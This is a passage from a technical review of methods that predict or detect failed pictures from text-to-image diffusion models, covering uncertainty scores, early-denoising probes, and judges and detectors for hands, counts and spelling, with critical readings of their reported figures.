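| Rarity score | 8.37 | 67.21% | 67.76% | 10.09 |

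Generative uncertainty gave the best FID of any single score on UViT, but realism and rarity both did slightly better on ADM, the other diffusion model in the table. The two pixel-based methods were little better than choosing images at random. Kou and colleagues also found a modest gain in their own, larger test of BayesDiff, where keeping 50,000 of 60,000 UViT images lowered FID from 7.24 to 6.81.

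Jazbec and colleagues also tried keeping the ADM images with the highest likelihood under the model itself. This again favoured plain pictures, and their FID of 11.86 was worse than that of randomly chosen images.

We can estimate what each filter discarded from the precision figures, because whether an image falls inside the region of real photographs doesn't depend on which other images the filter keeps. Of the 12,000 UViT images, about 7,300 were inside. Generative uncertainty kept about 6,400 of those, so of the 2,000 images it discarded, about 900 passed this test of realism and about 1,100, or 55%, failed. The share of discarded images that failed was 43% for BayesDiff and 86% for the realism score, and would be 39% if images were discarded at random. The realism score has an advantage here because, like precision, it depends on closeness to real photographs. Still, a service that filtered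 images by generative uncertainty would lose about four realistic images for every five unrealistic ones it removed.

Filtering by uncertainty also reduces diversity, though less than filtering by realism or rarity does. Some ImageNet categories have higher average uncertainty than others, so the filter removes more of their images and changes the mix of categories.

The best argument for generative uncertainty is that it adds information to the simpler scores, realism and rarity. Those two largely duplicate each other (rank correlation −0.85), and combining them on UViT gave an FID of 8.26, no better than realism alone. Generative uncertainty correlates only weakly with realism (−0.27), and combining it with realism lowered FID to 7.60.

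However, it takes much more computation, since five regenerations of 50 steps each add 250 network passes to the 50 that produced the picture. A lighter version regenerates the picture once, in 25 steps. On ADM, it reached an FID of 10.36, which keeps about four-fifths of the improvement with a tenth of the extra passes. A simple alternative to the full version is to use those 250 passes on five new seeds, which would give the user five more pictures to choose from.

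### What FID cannot show about one picture

FID describes a set of pictures, and a single picture has no covariance, so it has no meaningful FID. Removing a flawless picture from an overrepresented category can lower a set's FID, and removing a defective one from a rare category can raise it.

Kou and colleagues ran into this problem with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. When they sorted generated faces into five groups by uncertainty, FID followed a different trend from the one on ImageNet. Their explanation is that nearly all the faces were good enough, so FID mainly reflected how varied each group was.

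Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025) add in *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* that measures of this kind are uncertain too, because retraining the same model from a different starting point changes the result. Jazbec and colleagues repeated their test with three random seeds but used one trained copy of each generator, so their margins of error don't include the variation from retraining.

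Neither Jazbec and colleagues nor Kou and colleagues compare their scores with labels for individual images, so neither reports an AUROC for failures. Jazbec and colleagues show the 25 most and 25 least uncertain UViT images. Many of the most uncertain have obvious defects, and it is hard to tell what most of them depict. But these are the extreme 0.2% at each end of the ranking, and the hardest images to classify for a filter that discards one in six are much nearer the middle.

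The requests were also very simple, each consisting of one ImageNet category, such as "black swan", with no numbers, colours, written text or relations between objects. The test therefore measures how realistic the images look much more than whether they follow instructions, and leaves out most of the errors that current commercial generators make.

### Disagreement between experts

Berry and colleagues apply the same idea to text prompts. They use a mixture of experts, a network in which a router normally combines the outputs of several parallel components. Their main model merges four publicly available variants of Stable Diffusion, tuned for styles such as realistic photographs, anime and fantasy art.

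EMoE separates the experts at the first layer where the prompt influences the picture. Each path gets the same prompt and the same starting noise. After a single denoising step, EMoE reads a representation $m_i$ from the middle of the network on each path $i$. Each representation has $D = 81{,}920$ numbers, and the score is their average variance across the paths:

$$EU = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \mathrm{Var}_i\,(m_{i,d})$$

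A service could therefore reject or redirect a prompt before running the remaining steps. If it runs them, computing the score raises the average time for one image from 3.6 to 4.5 seconds. Berry and colleagues treat the score as a property of the prompt, although they compute it from only one starting noise.

Berry and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not samples from a posterior distribution, the range of weights that the training data support. Some of the experts' disagreement could reflect the difference between photographic and anime styles. To check, they repeated the analysis with four early versions of Stable Diffusion itself and found that the score was still informative.

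In one example, the prompt "Two teddy bears are sitting together in the grass" has low uncertainty, while its Finnish translation has high uncertainty. Across 10,000 prompts from COCO, a set of captions for everyday photographs, average uncertainty rose from 0.37 in English to 0.48 when translated into Finnish. The CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures match the original English captions, fell from 31.4 to 16.4.

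The score distinguished Finnish prompts from English ones with an AUROC of 0.739. This measures how well the score detects a language, which ordinary software can do almost perfectly, not how well it predicts failed pictures. Among prompts containing the word "pizza", which is the same in both languages, 47% of the Finnish ones fell in the lowest quarter for uncertainty, compared with 22% of the English ones. Finnish prompts with "pizza" also tended to produce pictures that matched the text better. The score therefore seems to depend on whether the model can connect particular words to images, and not only on the prompt's language.

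Within English, the signal is much weaker. Berry and colleagues divided 40,000 COCO prompts into quarters by uncertainty. The average CLIP score was 31.58 in the least uncertain quarter and 31.22 in the most uncertain, a gap of 0.36 points, while the gap between the two languages was 15. For 10,000 prompts from CC3M, a set of captions from the web, the average fell from 30.07 to 29.57. In both sets, the average fell with each step up in uncertainty, and with so many prompts the COCO trend is very unlikely to be chance. But a gap this small gives a service little reason to reject one English prompt and accept another.

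The Finnish test does show why a check on appearance alone isn't enough. The Finnish pictures matched their captions far worse than the English ones, but a model that predicts visual appeal without seeing the prompt gave them a higher average score, 5.92 against 5.74. Low visual appeal would therefore not have been a reason to filter them out.

### Comparing a caption with the prompt

Franchi and colleagues' method, PUNC, generates a picture, has a vision-language model describe it, and compares the description with the original prompt. If the two differ a lot, PUNC gives the prompt a high uncertainty.

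The method uses recall and precision to separate the kinds of uncertainty. Recall is the share of the prompt's content that reappears in the caption. The method treats low recall as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, on the theory that the model left out what it had not learned to draw. Precision is the share of the caption's content that was in the prompt. The method treats low precision as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, because a vague prompt leaves the model to fill in details.

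One version of the score counts matching words. Suppose the prompt is "twelve cups on a table", but the picture shows eleven and is captioned "eleven white cups on a wooden table". Four of the prompt's five words reappear, so recall is 0.8. A correct picture captioned "a dozen mugs stand on a table" repeats only three of the five, so its recall is 0.6, lower than the wrong picture's. Franchi and colleagues also use a version that compares words by meaning, which should give credit for "mugs" but could still rate "eleven" as very close to "twelve".

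Recall is also loosely linked to epistemic uncertainty. An object may be missing because the model never learned to draw it, but a model that usually draws it can leave it out with some random seeds.

Franchi and colleagues tested whether PUNC could distinguish ordinary prompts, based on ImageNet pictures, from prompts about subjects they expected the generators to handle less well. Averaged over four generators, a word-matching version of recall had an AUROC of 0.91 for microscope images, 0.89 for satellite images and 0.57 for textures. The word-matching version of precision scored almost exactly 1 for deliberately vague prompts, such as "An image of" followed by a category name. This is unsurprising because any full caption will contain many words that such a short prompt does not.

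As with EMoE, the labels apply to prompts, not to individual images. PUNC is therefore counted as right if it flags a well-drawn satellite view and wrong if it flags a botched picture of a fish. These results provide little evidence about whether PUNC can distinguish good pictures from bad ones.

Like a separate judge model, PUNC does not use the generator's weights or internal states. Its results also depend heavily on the captioner. Franchi and colleagues tested other vision-language models in the supplement to *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*. On microscope prompts, the same word-matching score had an AUROC of 0.91 with Molmo as the captioner, 0.69 with LLaVA-Next and 0.47 with Llama 3.2. The generators were the same, so the differences reflect what each captioner's descriptions included and how they were worded.

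### When the versions agree on a mistake

Disagreement between versions can reveal only part of their error. Suppose a correct picture has the CLIP features $e^*$, and the $M$ versions of the generator produce pictures with features $e_1$ to $e_M$ and average $\bar e$. Their average squared distance from the correct picture splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert e_m - e^* \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert e_m - \bar e \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar e - e^* \rVert^2$$

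The first term on the right is the disagreement between the versions. The second is the error they share, which comparing them cannot detect. The equation holds for each correct picture, even though there may be many. If every version of a generator draws a yellow-green tennis ball when the prompt specifies a white one, the first term is small even though the picture is wrong.

Changing only the last layer probably makes such errors more common. All the versions of UViT share more than 99.99% of their parameters, so they are likely to make the same mistakes when those arise in earlier layers. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, argue that last-layer methods miss too much for this reason. They trained a small diffusion model on points in nine clusters. It sometimes generated points between the clusters, where there were no training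 data. BayesDiff gave those points low uncertainty, and a last-layer method gave them even lower uncertainty.

Their alternative, FLARE, samples weights at random from the whole network and leaves out the randomness of the sampling process. They tested it on three sets of synthetic waves. For each set, they trained a classifier to distinguish generated waves from real ones and measured how much each filter reduced the classifier's advantage over guessing. FLARE removed between 74% and 93% of that advantage, and BayesDiff between 10% and 42%. The last-layer method removed 59% at best, and at worst made the generated waves easier to detect. Gupta and colleagues did not test image generators, and their last-layer method doesn't use CLIP features, so its poor results may not carry over to generative uncertainty.

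Another way to look for disagreement is to keep the weights fixed and change the seed. S-QUBED, Mei and colleagues' method for video, also relies on the spread among generations. Franchi and colleagues simply compared two pictures from the same prompt and treated a large difference as a sign of uncertainty. On microscope prompts, the average AUROC was 0.47 for pixel comparisons and 0.24 for LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity. An AUROC below 0.5 means the pictures for less familiar prompts tended to be more alike than those for ordinary ones. With SDXL and satellite prompts, the AUROC for pixel comparisons fell to 0.09.

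Using more pictures didn't solve the problem. For PixArt-Σ, another of the four generators, going from two pictures to seven lowered the LPIPS result on microscope prompts from 0.24 to 0.12. Comparing two pictures through CLIP features worked better but was still weak, with AUROCs of 0.63 for microscope images, 0.66 for satellite images and 0.53 for textures. One plausible explanation is that a generator produces much the same stock texture for every microscope prompt, whatever the seed. Two such pictures would look alike even if neither showed what the prompt described.

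High uncertainty can be just as misleading when a picture is unusual but correct. Under BayesDiff, one of the most uncertain of the 12,000 UViT images was a good picture of a dog. Jazbec and colleagues describe most of their least uncertain images as typical examples of their categories. A filter that keeps such images will tend to remove pictures with odd angles, rare varieties or crowded scenes along with the defective ones.

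## Can failure be seen before the image is finished?

Estimating a generator's uncertainty takes extra runs, and the result measures how much those runs disagree rather than whether the picture fails. A probe learns from examples of good and bad pictures, so it can score a picture from a single unfinished run. Some warnings are available before the first denoising step.

### Risk in the prompt alone

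The Compositional Stress Index, from *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, measures how far the encoding of a whole prompt departs from what its parts would predict. For "a studio photo of a blue pizza", the parts are "blue", "pizza" and the setting. The researchers fitted a simple model to common combinations, such as red pizza, so that it predicts the whole encoding from the encodings of the three parts. If $h$ is the real encoding and $\hat h$ the predicted one, the relative error is

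$$R = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The text-only index averages this error for two versions of the model:

$$\mathrm{CSI}_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_{\text{linear}}) + z(R_{\text{bilinear}})\right]$$

The linear version adds contributions from the parts, and the bilinear one also includes interactions between attribute and object. $z$ expresses each error relative to the median and spread for common prompts. A high index means the encoder's representation of "blue pizza" differs from the sum of its representations of "blue" and "pizza".

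The test used 216 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same object and setting, but one had a common attribute and the other a rare one. The index perfectly separated the common prompts from the rare ones for the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because word frequency alone reached an AUROC of 0.79 and the researchers had fitted the model only to common combinations.

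The index also tracked failure among the rare prompts, which is a better sign. Its rank correlation with the rate of wrong attributes, as labelled by the vision-language model BLIP, was 0.68. However, the full index includes measurements that depend on attention inside the denoising network. The researchers warn that its results may not hold for the text-only version, and the AUROC of 0.89 for predicting wrong attributes appears to come from the full index.

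Other prompt-only methods predict the average score of the images generated from a prompt. *PQPP* (2024) introduced the first manually labelled benchmark for this task, and *Naïve PAINE* (2026) predicts how well a particular generator will do on a prompt.

### A place to detect a defect may not be a place to repair it

If the text encoder shows that "blue pizza" is risky, making its encoding look more like that of a common prompt does not necessarily improve the picture. The study that introduced the index trained small additions to the encoder to do this. They reduced the error $R$, but on six prompts with five seeds each, the share of the object's pixels in the requested colour fell by 6.8 percentage points. Changing the attention inside the denoising network instead raised that share by 2.7 points on the same prompts.

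They found a similar mismatch within the denoising network. In the deepest layers of the network's first half, a larger share of the attention to the attribute word landed on the object for common prompts than for rare ones. No other part of the network favoured common prompts as much on average. Yet strengthening attention to the colour word in those layers had no detectable effect. Strengthening it in the second half raised the share of correctly coloured pixels by 0.6 points in SDXL and 0.8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but neither gain remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of places tested.

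In a separate check on SDXL, the background shifted towards the requested colour as much as the object did, so this "repair" may just tint the whole picture. The evidence for where to repair a picture is weak. The evidence that reducing a warning score need not reduce the failures it predicts is stronger. Repairing the encoder could still work, because these additions were trained only to shrink $R$, and training them to improve the pictures directly might work better.

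### Why a scattered map is a warning

Once denoising starts, a probe can also use cross-attention, the calculation through which the words of the prompt influence each part of the picture. The network divides the unfinished picture into patches and gives every word a weight at every patch:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The rows of $Q$ represent patches, the rows of $K$ represent words, and $d$ is the length of each row. The softmax turns the results for each patch into weights that add up to one. The larger a word's weight, the more it influences how that patch changes. The weights for "bird" across all the patches form the map for that word. FLUX and similar models process words and patches in a single attention calculation, but researchers can extract comparable maps from it.

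One prompt in Cui and colleagues' study describes a jar, roses, a doily and a marble bird by a stucco wall. Early in denoising, the map for "bird" was scattered, and the bird came out badly. In another example, the map for a child's building blocks was also diffuse, and the blocks never appeared.

A likely explanation is that an object needs a region of its own. If neighbouring patches all draw heavily on "bird", later steps can refine that region into a bird. If the weight on "bird" is low everywhere, other objects may take up the space. But the examples show only that scattered maps and bad objects occur together, not that the scattering causes the failure.

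Scattered attention isn't always a bad sign, because a correct picture of five swans needs attention in five places. Cui and colleagues found that attention typically collapsed onto a single region when a picture had too few objects, and often broke into several weak patches when it had too many. A rule that always treated scattered attention as a sign of failure would therefore misjudge many prompts, which is one reason to train a probe on examples.

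In *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection*, Zhang, Liu and Hong (2026) use a simpler measure that needs no training. They run the first few steps for each seed and average the attention to the prompt's main noun across the picture. For a prompt about a kitten chasing a butterfly, the worst of 100 seeds gave too much weight to "chasing" and produced a kitten with distorted legs.

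### Predicting a score from the first few steps

Diffusion Probe, from Cui and colleagues, feeds attention maps into a small image-processing network. The network predicts the score the finished picture will get from ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences between generated pictures. Cui and colleagues used COCO captions as prompts, with 15,000 for training and another 5,000 for testing. Each picture took 25 steps to generate. The table gives the probe's AUROC when it used maps from different steps.

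| Generator | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The probe predicts poorly after the first step, and for SDXL it is barely better than guessing. Most of the improvement comes by step 5, and accuracy levels off after step 10. FLUX took 14.7 seconds to make a full picture. Running ten seeds for five steps and finishing only the most promising one took 42.6 seconds, compared with 147 seconds to finish all ten. This saves a lot of time for someone who would otherwise make ten pictures, but it takes almost three times as long as making one.

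*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Guo, Wei and Jing, 2026) describes Probe-Select, which uses the activations of one layer inside the denoising network instead of attention maps. Some layers show the outlines and arrangement of objects while the picture is still mostly noise. For each generator, Guo and colleagues trained the probe on runs from 100,000 captions, with five seeds per caption. It learned to rank the runs by their final scores and to match each run with its prompt.

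On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the probe predicted the final ImageReward score better after more steps. The rank correlation between prediction and score was 0.29 after 5% of the steps, 0.78 after 10% and 0.99 after 20%. On FLUX.1-dev, the correlation was 0.99 with the training to match runs with prompts and 0.66 without it.

If a service starts $N$ seeds, runs a fraction $\eta$ of the steps and then finishes only the best $K$, its cost relative to finishing all of them is

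$$\eta + (1-\eta)\frac{K}{N}$$

Starting five images from different seeds, checking them after 20% of the steps and finishing only one takes 64% fewer steps than finishing all five, but still 1.8 times as many as generating a single image.

Guo and colleagues' correlation of 0.99 should be treated with caution. Diffusion Probe, which uses attention maps rather than activations, reached only 0.76 on the same generator (FLUX.1-dev), at the same point in the run and with the same reward model. The activations may contain more information than the attention maps. But Guo and colleagues' correlation also stayed at 0.99 from 20% to 60% of the steps, even though the picture became much clearer.

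Their reported benefits are also hard to reconcile. Choosing one of five seeds raised FLUX.1-dev's average ImageReward score from 0.92 to 1.79. In a separate experiment on 1,000 captions, choosing one of 100 seeds raised it only from about 0.95 to 1.45, although a larger pool should offer better pictures. That is still a substantial gain, and 1.45 is the safer figure to rely on.

### Stopping a run and trying another seed

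HEaD+, the system in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, predicts more specifically which of the requested objects will be missing. A language model first lists the objects in the prompt. At a chosen step, the system decodes a blurry preview of the final picture. For each object, a trained network uses this preview, the object's name and its attention map to predict whether the object will appear. If it predicts that any object will be missing, the system stops the run and restarts with a new seed.

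The training data, called InsideGen, contain about 45,000 pictures from 4,100 prompts, with 11 seeds for each prompt. The pictures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, both released in 2022, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current generators. Still, they show why restarting can help. For prompts with four objects, a single run of Stable Diffusion 2 included all four 31% of the time, but at least one of the 11 seeds did so for 80% of the prompts.

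The researchers tested HEaD+ on Stable Diffusion 2, which takes 50 steps per picture. They measured how often the network detected missing objects and how often it correctly recognized objects that were present. They then simulated how much time HEaD+ would save a service trying to generate a picture with no missing objects.

| Step of the check | Missing objects caught | Present objects passed | Simulated time saved |
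|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 38% |
| 10 | 58% | 90% | 30% |
| 16 | 64% | 94% | 30% |
| 20 | 65% | 95% | 27% |
| 25 | 77% | 93% | 14% |

An early check misses more failures but saves more time on each one it catches. A run halted at step 5 has used only a tenth of its steps. By step 25, half the work is done, so the check's better accuracy doesn't make up for the lost time.

With a 90% rate for each object, the system also throws away about a third of the good runs at step 5. A run that would include all four objects continues only if the network passes every one of them, which happens about 66% of the time ($0.90^4$).

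The time savings depend on some doubtful assumptions. The simulation overstates the saving by giving the network four chances to spot a failure in a bad four-object run, as if all four objects were missing. It also understates the saving by counting all 50 steps for a wrongly halted run. If only one object is missing and each halted run counts only the steps it used, the saving is about 23% for a check at step 5 and 10% for a check at step 25. The simulation also leaves out the effort of recognising a complete picture, so a final check is still needed.

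Restarting helps less when a generator rarely succeeds. On prompts for five objects, PixArt-α, a somewhat newer model, included all five in 8.8% of pictures. HEaD+, with a limit of five restarts, raised that to 12.7%. This is well below the 37% chance of getting at least one complete picture from five independent tries at 8.8% each. Either a few easy prompts account for most of the successes, or HEaD+ often lets an incomplete run finish before it reaches a complete one.

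An extra component predicts where each object will end up. If a prompt asks for one object to the left of another and the predicted positions look wrong, the system can also restart. Among Stable Diffusion 2 images that contained both objects, this raised the share with the right arrangement from 42% to 56%.

### Previews need a trained reader

The preview contributed more to HEaD+ than the attention maps did. At step 25, the network caught 75% of missing objects using only the preview and the object's name, and 62% using only the attention map and the name. With all three, it caught 77%.

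Guo and colleagues got a much worse result from previews. They decoded one after 20% of the steps and scored it with BLIP, a model trained on finished pictures. The rank correlation with the final score was only 0.52, compared with 0.98 for their probe. The HEaD+ network, by contrast, was trained on previews and had a simpler task at a later step. In image editing, *From Scale to Speed* (2026) likewise finds that preview scores track final quality more closely at later steps.

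A preview can also guide a correction instead of a restart. *PreviewDiff* (2026) uses a judge model to inspect previews, identify what is going wrong and split the run into several branches with targeted changes. On SDXL, its average score rose from 2.17 to 2.86 as the number of steps increased, compared with 1.91 to 2.71 for finishing several separate pictures and choosing the best with the same numbers of steps. The lead is modest, and part of it may reflect the judge models' biases, because the same two models guided the search and helped score the results.

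### What the probes learned to predict

Diffusion Probe's target, an automatic preference score, is an unreliable measure of whether a picture follows its prompt. For example, Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, show that ImageReward gave its lowest score for the prompt "Four dogs on the street" to a picture with exactly four dogs. A probe that predicted this score perfectly would warn against a correct picture.

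The AUROC for Diffusion Probe also depends on an unusual definition of failure. Cui and colleagues counted a picture as bad if its score was below the median of the test set, so half of the pictures failed however good they were. They also chose test pictures with a wide range of scores, which makes ranking easier than in a typical batch of similar pictures. A user study found 74% agreement between the probe and human preferences, but people can prefer one picture to another without thinking that either has failed.

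For HEaD+, the labels come from OWLv2, an object detector that searches a picture for whatever a user names. This is closer to a real test of the request, but it checks only whether each kind of object is present. If the request is for twelve cups, a picture with eleven still passes. OWLv2 also judged the final pictures, so the measured improvement may partly reflect HEaD+ learning the detector's mistakes.

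When a service uses a probe to choose a picture and then reports the score the probe learned to predict, the result is weak evidence of other kinds of quality. Guo and colleagues partly address this by also reporting other measures. When they selected FLUX.1-dev pictures by predicted ImageReward score, the CLIP score rose from 30.9 to 33.0. This suggests that the pictures did match their prompts better, although CLIP is also an automatic scorer and can miss some flaws.

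### Hard prompts or bad seeds?

The published accuracies pool pictures from many prompts, so a probe may do well by recognising difficult prompts without telling good seeds from bad. Difficulty varies a great deal between prompts in HEaD+'s data. If every four-object prompt had the same chance of success on each seed, at least 97% of them would have succeeded with one or more of the 11 seeds. Only 80% did, so many prompts are much harder than average.

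Kim and Mills tested the two abilities separately. They trained small networks to predict a picture's preference score from the prompt and starting noise, before any denoising. For DreamShaper, a model derived from SDXL, the best rank correlation across pictures was 0.73. They then used the same predictor to choose the most promising of 100 starting noises for each prompt.

Choosing the seed with the best predicted score out of 100 raised the average score from 0.3461 to 0.3464, a gain about a two-hundredth the size of the difference between DreamShaper and SDXL on the same prompts. If a correlation of 0.73 had held among the seeds for a single prompt, the gain should have been about 1.8 times the standard deviation between seeds. The predictor had evidently learned which prompts score well but almost nothing about which seed to choose.

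The same problem probably affects Diffusion Probe, though less severely. Using it to choose among ten seeds raised the average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82 for SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 for FLUX.1-dev. A larger gain was possible, since Guo and colleagues raised FLUX.1-dev's score from about 0.95 to 1.36 by choosing among ten seeds, also on COCO captions. The settings differ, but a gain one-tenth as large suggests that much of Diffusion Probe's AUROC of 0.88 on FLUX.1-dev comes from telling easy prompts from hard ones. The jump in accuracy between steps 1 and 5 doesn't rule this out, since a prompt's difficulty may take a few steps to show in the attention maps.

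Probe-Select seems able to distinguish between seeds, even on the more cautious of its two sets of results. Zhang and colleagues' attention measure compares only seeds for the same prompt, so hard prompts can't inflate its gains. It works much better on the older of two generators, however. On DrawBench, a set of varied test prompts, it raised the average ImageReward score from 0.01 to 0.28 for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only from 0.8133 to 0.8138 for the newer Hunyuan-DiT.

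Rewriting a hard prompt may help more than changing the seed. Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts with low predicted scores, and FLUX.1-dev's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.10. That gain was twice what they got from choosing a seed and matched the gain from a heavier language-model method.

### Fingers, exact counts and spelling

None of these probes has a measured accuracy for malformed hands, exact counts or misspelled words. Cui and colleagues show pictures with distorted anatomy that received low predicted scores, and failed attempts at four flamingos, five swans and a woman with four cups. Selected examples can show that a probe sometimes detects such errors, but not how often it misses them or raises false alarms.

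Counts are the most promising of the three. *CountSteer* (2025) reports that the approximate number of objects begins to emerge within the first few denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. That model almost always failed on requests for more than four objects, so the main analysis covered only one to four. For *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), Li, Le and colleagues generated 300 pictures for each of four prompts, and the attention maps of correct and incorrect pictures tended to form separate clusters. This comparison holds the prompt fixed, as a fair test of a probe should, but it doesn't show how often a prediction based on the clusters would be wrong. Larger counts may also be harder to predict early if, as in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they depend partly on the fine detail of the noise.

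*TextGuider* (2025) found that when attention was weak or misplaced in the early steps, the finished image often lacked the requested words. The researchers used this pattern to steer the generator and did not test how well it predicts failure. The pattern also concerns missing text and may not reveal misspellings, since a misspelled sign can have its letters in the right place.

Fingers are small, so their number may become clear only late in the run. Guo and colleagues suggest that their probe predicts some scores less well because those scores depend on fine detail that becomes reliable only later. If so, checking hands after 20% of the steps would miss many errors, and waiting longer would save much less computation.

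All these methods also need access to the generator's internal calculations. Outside researchers can get that for open models such as Qwen-Image, from 2025, the newest open model Cui and colleagues tested. For closed models such as GPT-Image-2, only the developer could train such a probe.

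## Can errors be caught in a finished image?

Anyone can check a finished image, even when the generator's internals are not public. The check comes too late to save computing time, but it can cover details such as fingers and spelling that an early probe may miss. A checker may score the image's overall appeal, answer questions about it or look for one kind of defect. Some systems add a calibrator, which estimates how likely a judge model's answer is to be right.

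### What the checkers measure

Developers train preference scores on people's choices between two pictures made from the same prompt. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each picture a score $s$ and assumes that the chance of people preferring picture $a$ to picture $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a score trained this way on about 5 million votes, covering more than 100 generators.

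Only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction. Adding ten points to the score of every picture for a given prompt would leave the predictions unchanged, so the votes can't establish a score below which a picture has failed. That score's developers say it doesn't explicitly check whether a picture follows the prompt, and they add separate scores for missing content and unwanted additions.

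Judge models can check the prompt more directly. The judge in *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) splits a prompt into $K$ yes-or-no questions and averages the answers:

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(q_k, y)$$

Here $J$ is 1 if picture $y$ passes question $q_k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the questions for "twelve cups on a table" are "Are there cups?", "Are they on a table?" and "Are there twelve?" A picture with eleven cups on a table scores two-thirds, the same as one with twelve cups on the floor. The average is useful for ranking pictures, but a service trying to catch failures should require a "yes" to every question.

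Other checkers look for a single property. An object detector can find and count the cups. To check spelling, a program reads the text in the picture with optical character recognition and compares it with the required words. *Mage-Flow* (2026) averages the results over all the required phrases. This spelling check can miss errors where the right words are attached to the wrong facts, like the mislabelled percentages in Boogu-Image's chart.

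### Hands and limbs

General preference scores judge hands poorly. In *HandEval* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), eight experts rated the hands in 100 images from ten generators, including FLUX.1 and Midjourney v6.1. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.003 for PickScore and 0.06 for HPSv2, two widely used preference scores. It was 0.28 for ImageReward, the score that Diffusion Probe learned to predict.

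HandEval itself reached 0.66, although its training used no human ratings. Wang and colleagues took about 24,000 photographs of real hands as good examples and made a damaged copy of each, using a tool that redraws part of a picture. The copies had missing fingers, fused parts or unnatural skin. Every image in the test was generated, so a model that had learned from these pairs only to tell photographs from generated images would gain little from that ability.

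The skill therefore seems to carry over from one redrawing tool to other generators. But the test used only 100 images, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.76, and all ten generators predate 2026. Wang and colleagues also report only correlations, so readers can't tell how many malformed hands a given cut-off would catch.

*ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing vision-language model, without retraining it, to detect errors across the whole body. It runs a separate check for each type of error, such as a missing arm or a deformed face. Each check gives the model a close-up of each person and ten labelled examples similar to the picture. The system flags the picture if any check finds a defect in any close-up.

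Burgess and colleagues tested ArtifactLens on five datasets of generated pictures of people. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that have a defect) and recall (the share of defective pictures flagged). With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, ArtifactLens scored 0.817. The same model with plain instructions scored 0.560, and the best detector trained specifically for the task scored 0.758. ArtifactLens still scored 0.744 with only 400 labelled images, whereas specialised detectors typically need tens of thousands.

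These scores are less impressive than they look. About two-thirds of the images in the datasets have defects, so simply flagging every image would give an F1 of about 0.81. Precision and recall are more revealing:

| Detector | Defective images flagged | Precision | Sound images flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain instructions | 44% | 82% | 20% |
| Best specialised detector | 76% | 77% | 45% |
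| ArtifactLens with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 76% | 60% |

The last column is a rough estimate from the average precision, recall and defect rate across the datasets. On these figures, the adaptation mostly made Gemini more likely to flag any picture, and only slightly better at telling defective pictures from ones without defects. Some of the apparent false alarms may come from disputable labels. When ten people checked 600 of the images for defective hands, their majority verdict scored an F1 of only 0.70.

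Specialised detectors can do much worse on images from other sources. The best one scored 0.865 on its own dataset but 0.611 on images from the video generator Pika. ArtifactLens avoids this problem by using fresh labels from each dataset, so its results don't show how well it would handle a new generator without such labels. The newest generators in the datasets, such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, are from 2024.

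### Whether a judge finds the right defect

A judge model can correctly flag an image for the wrong reason. *SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judge models for this on 950 images, including images from newer generators such as Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 [klein]. Half of the images have one obvious defect, such as an extra finger, 356 are real photographs, and the remaining 119 are generated scenes without the chosen defect. The researchers added the defect to a copy of each of these 119 scenes by having another model redraw part of the body.

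The judges answered four multiple-choice questions about each defective image, with no memory of their earlier answers. The questions were whether there was a defect, which part of the scene it was in, which box surrounded it and which description fitted it.

| Judge | Defective images flagged | Real photographs passed | All four answers right on defective images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 50% | 53% |
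| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 68% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83% | 93% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 100% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 100% | 2% |
| Human raters | 100% | nearly 100% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged almost every defect but also half of the real photographs, so its flag only doubles the odds that a picture is defective. A flag from the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite multiplies those odds by about 12.

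Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers contain real information about the defects. It answered all three follow-up questions correctly for 54% of the defective images, compared with 0.8% for random guessing. It flagged a defect but got every follow-up question wrong in only 5.5% of cases. Many of its other mistakes involved location, and a model may recognise a malformed hand but be unable to match it to the right box.

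But when the defect was absent, the same model tended to choose one anyway. For the 119 generated scenes without the chosen defect, the correct answer to all three follow-up questions was "none of these". Gemini 3.1 Pro did not answer all three correctly for any of these scenes. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 96% of the real photographs but only 1% of these scenes. Listing possible defects may encourage guessing, but human raters still got 99% right. A judge's specific explanation is therefore weak evidence that the defect exists.

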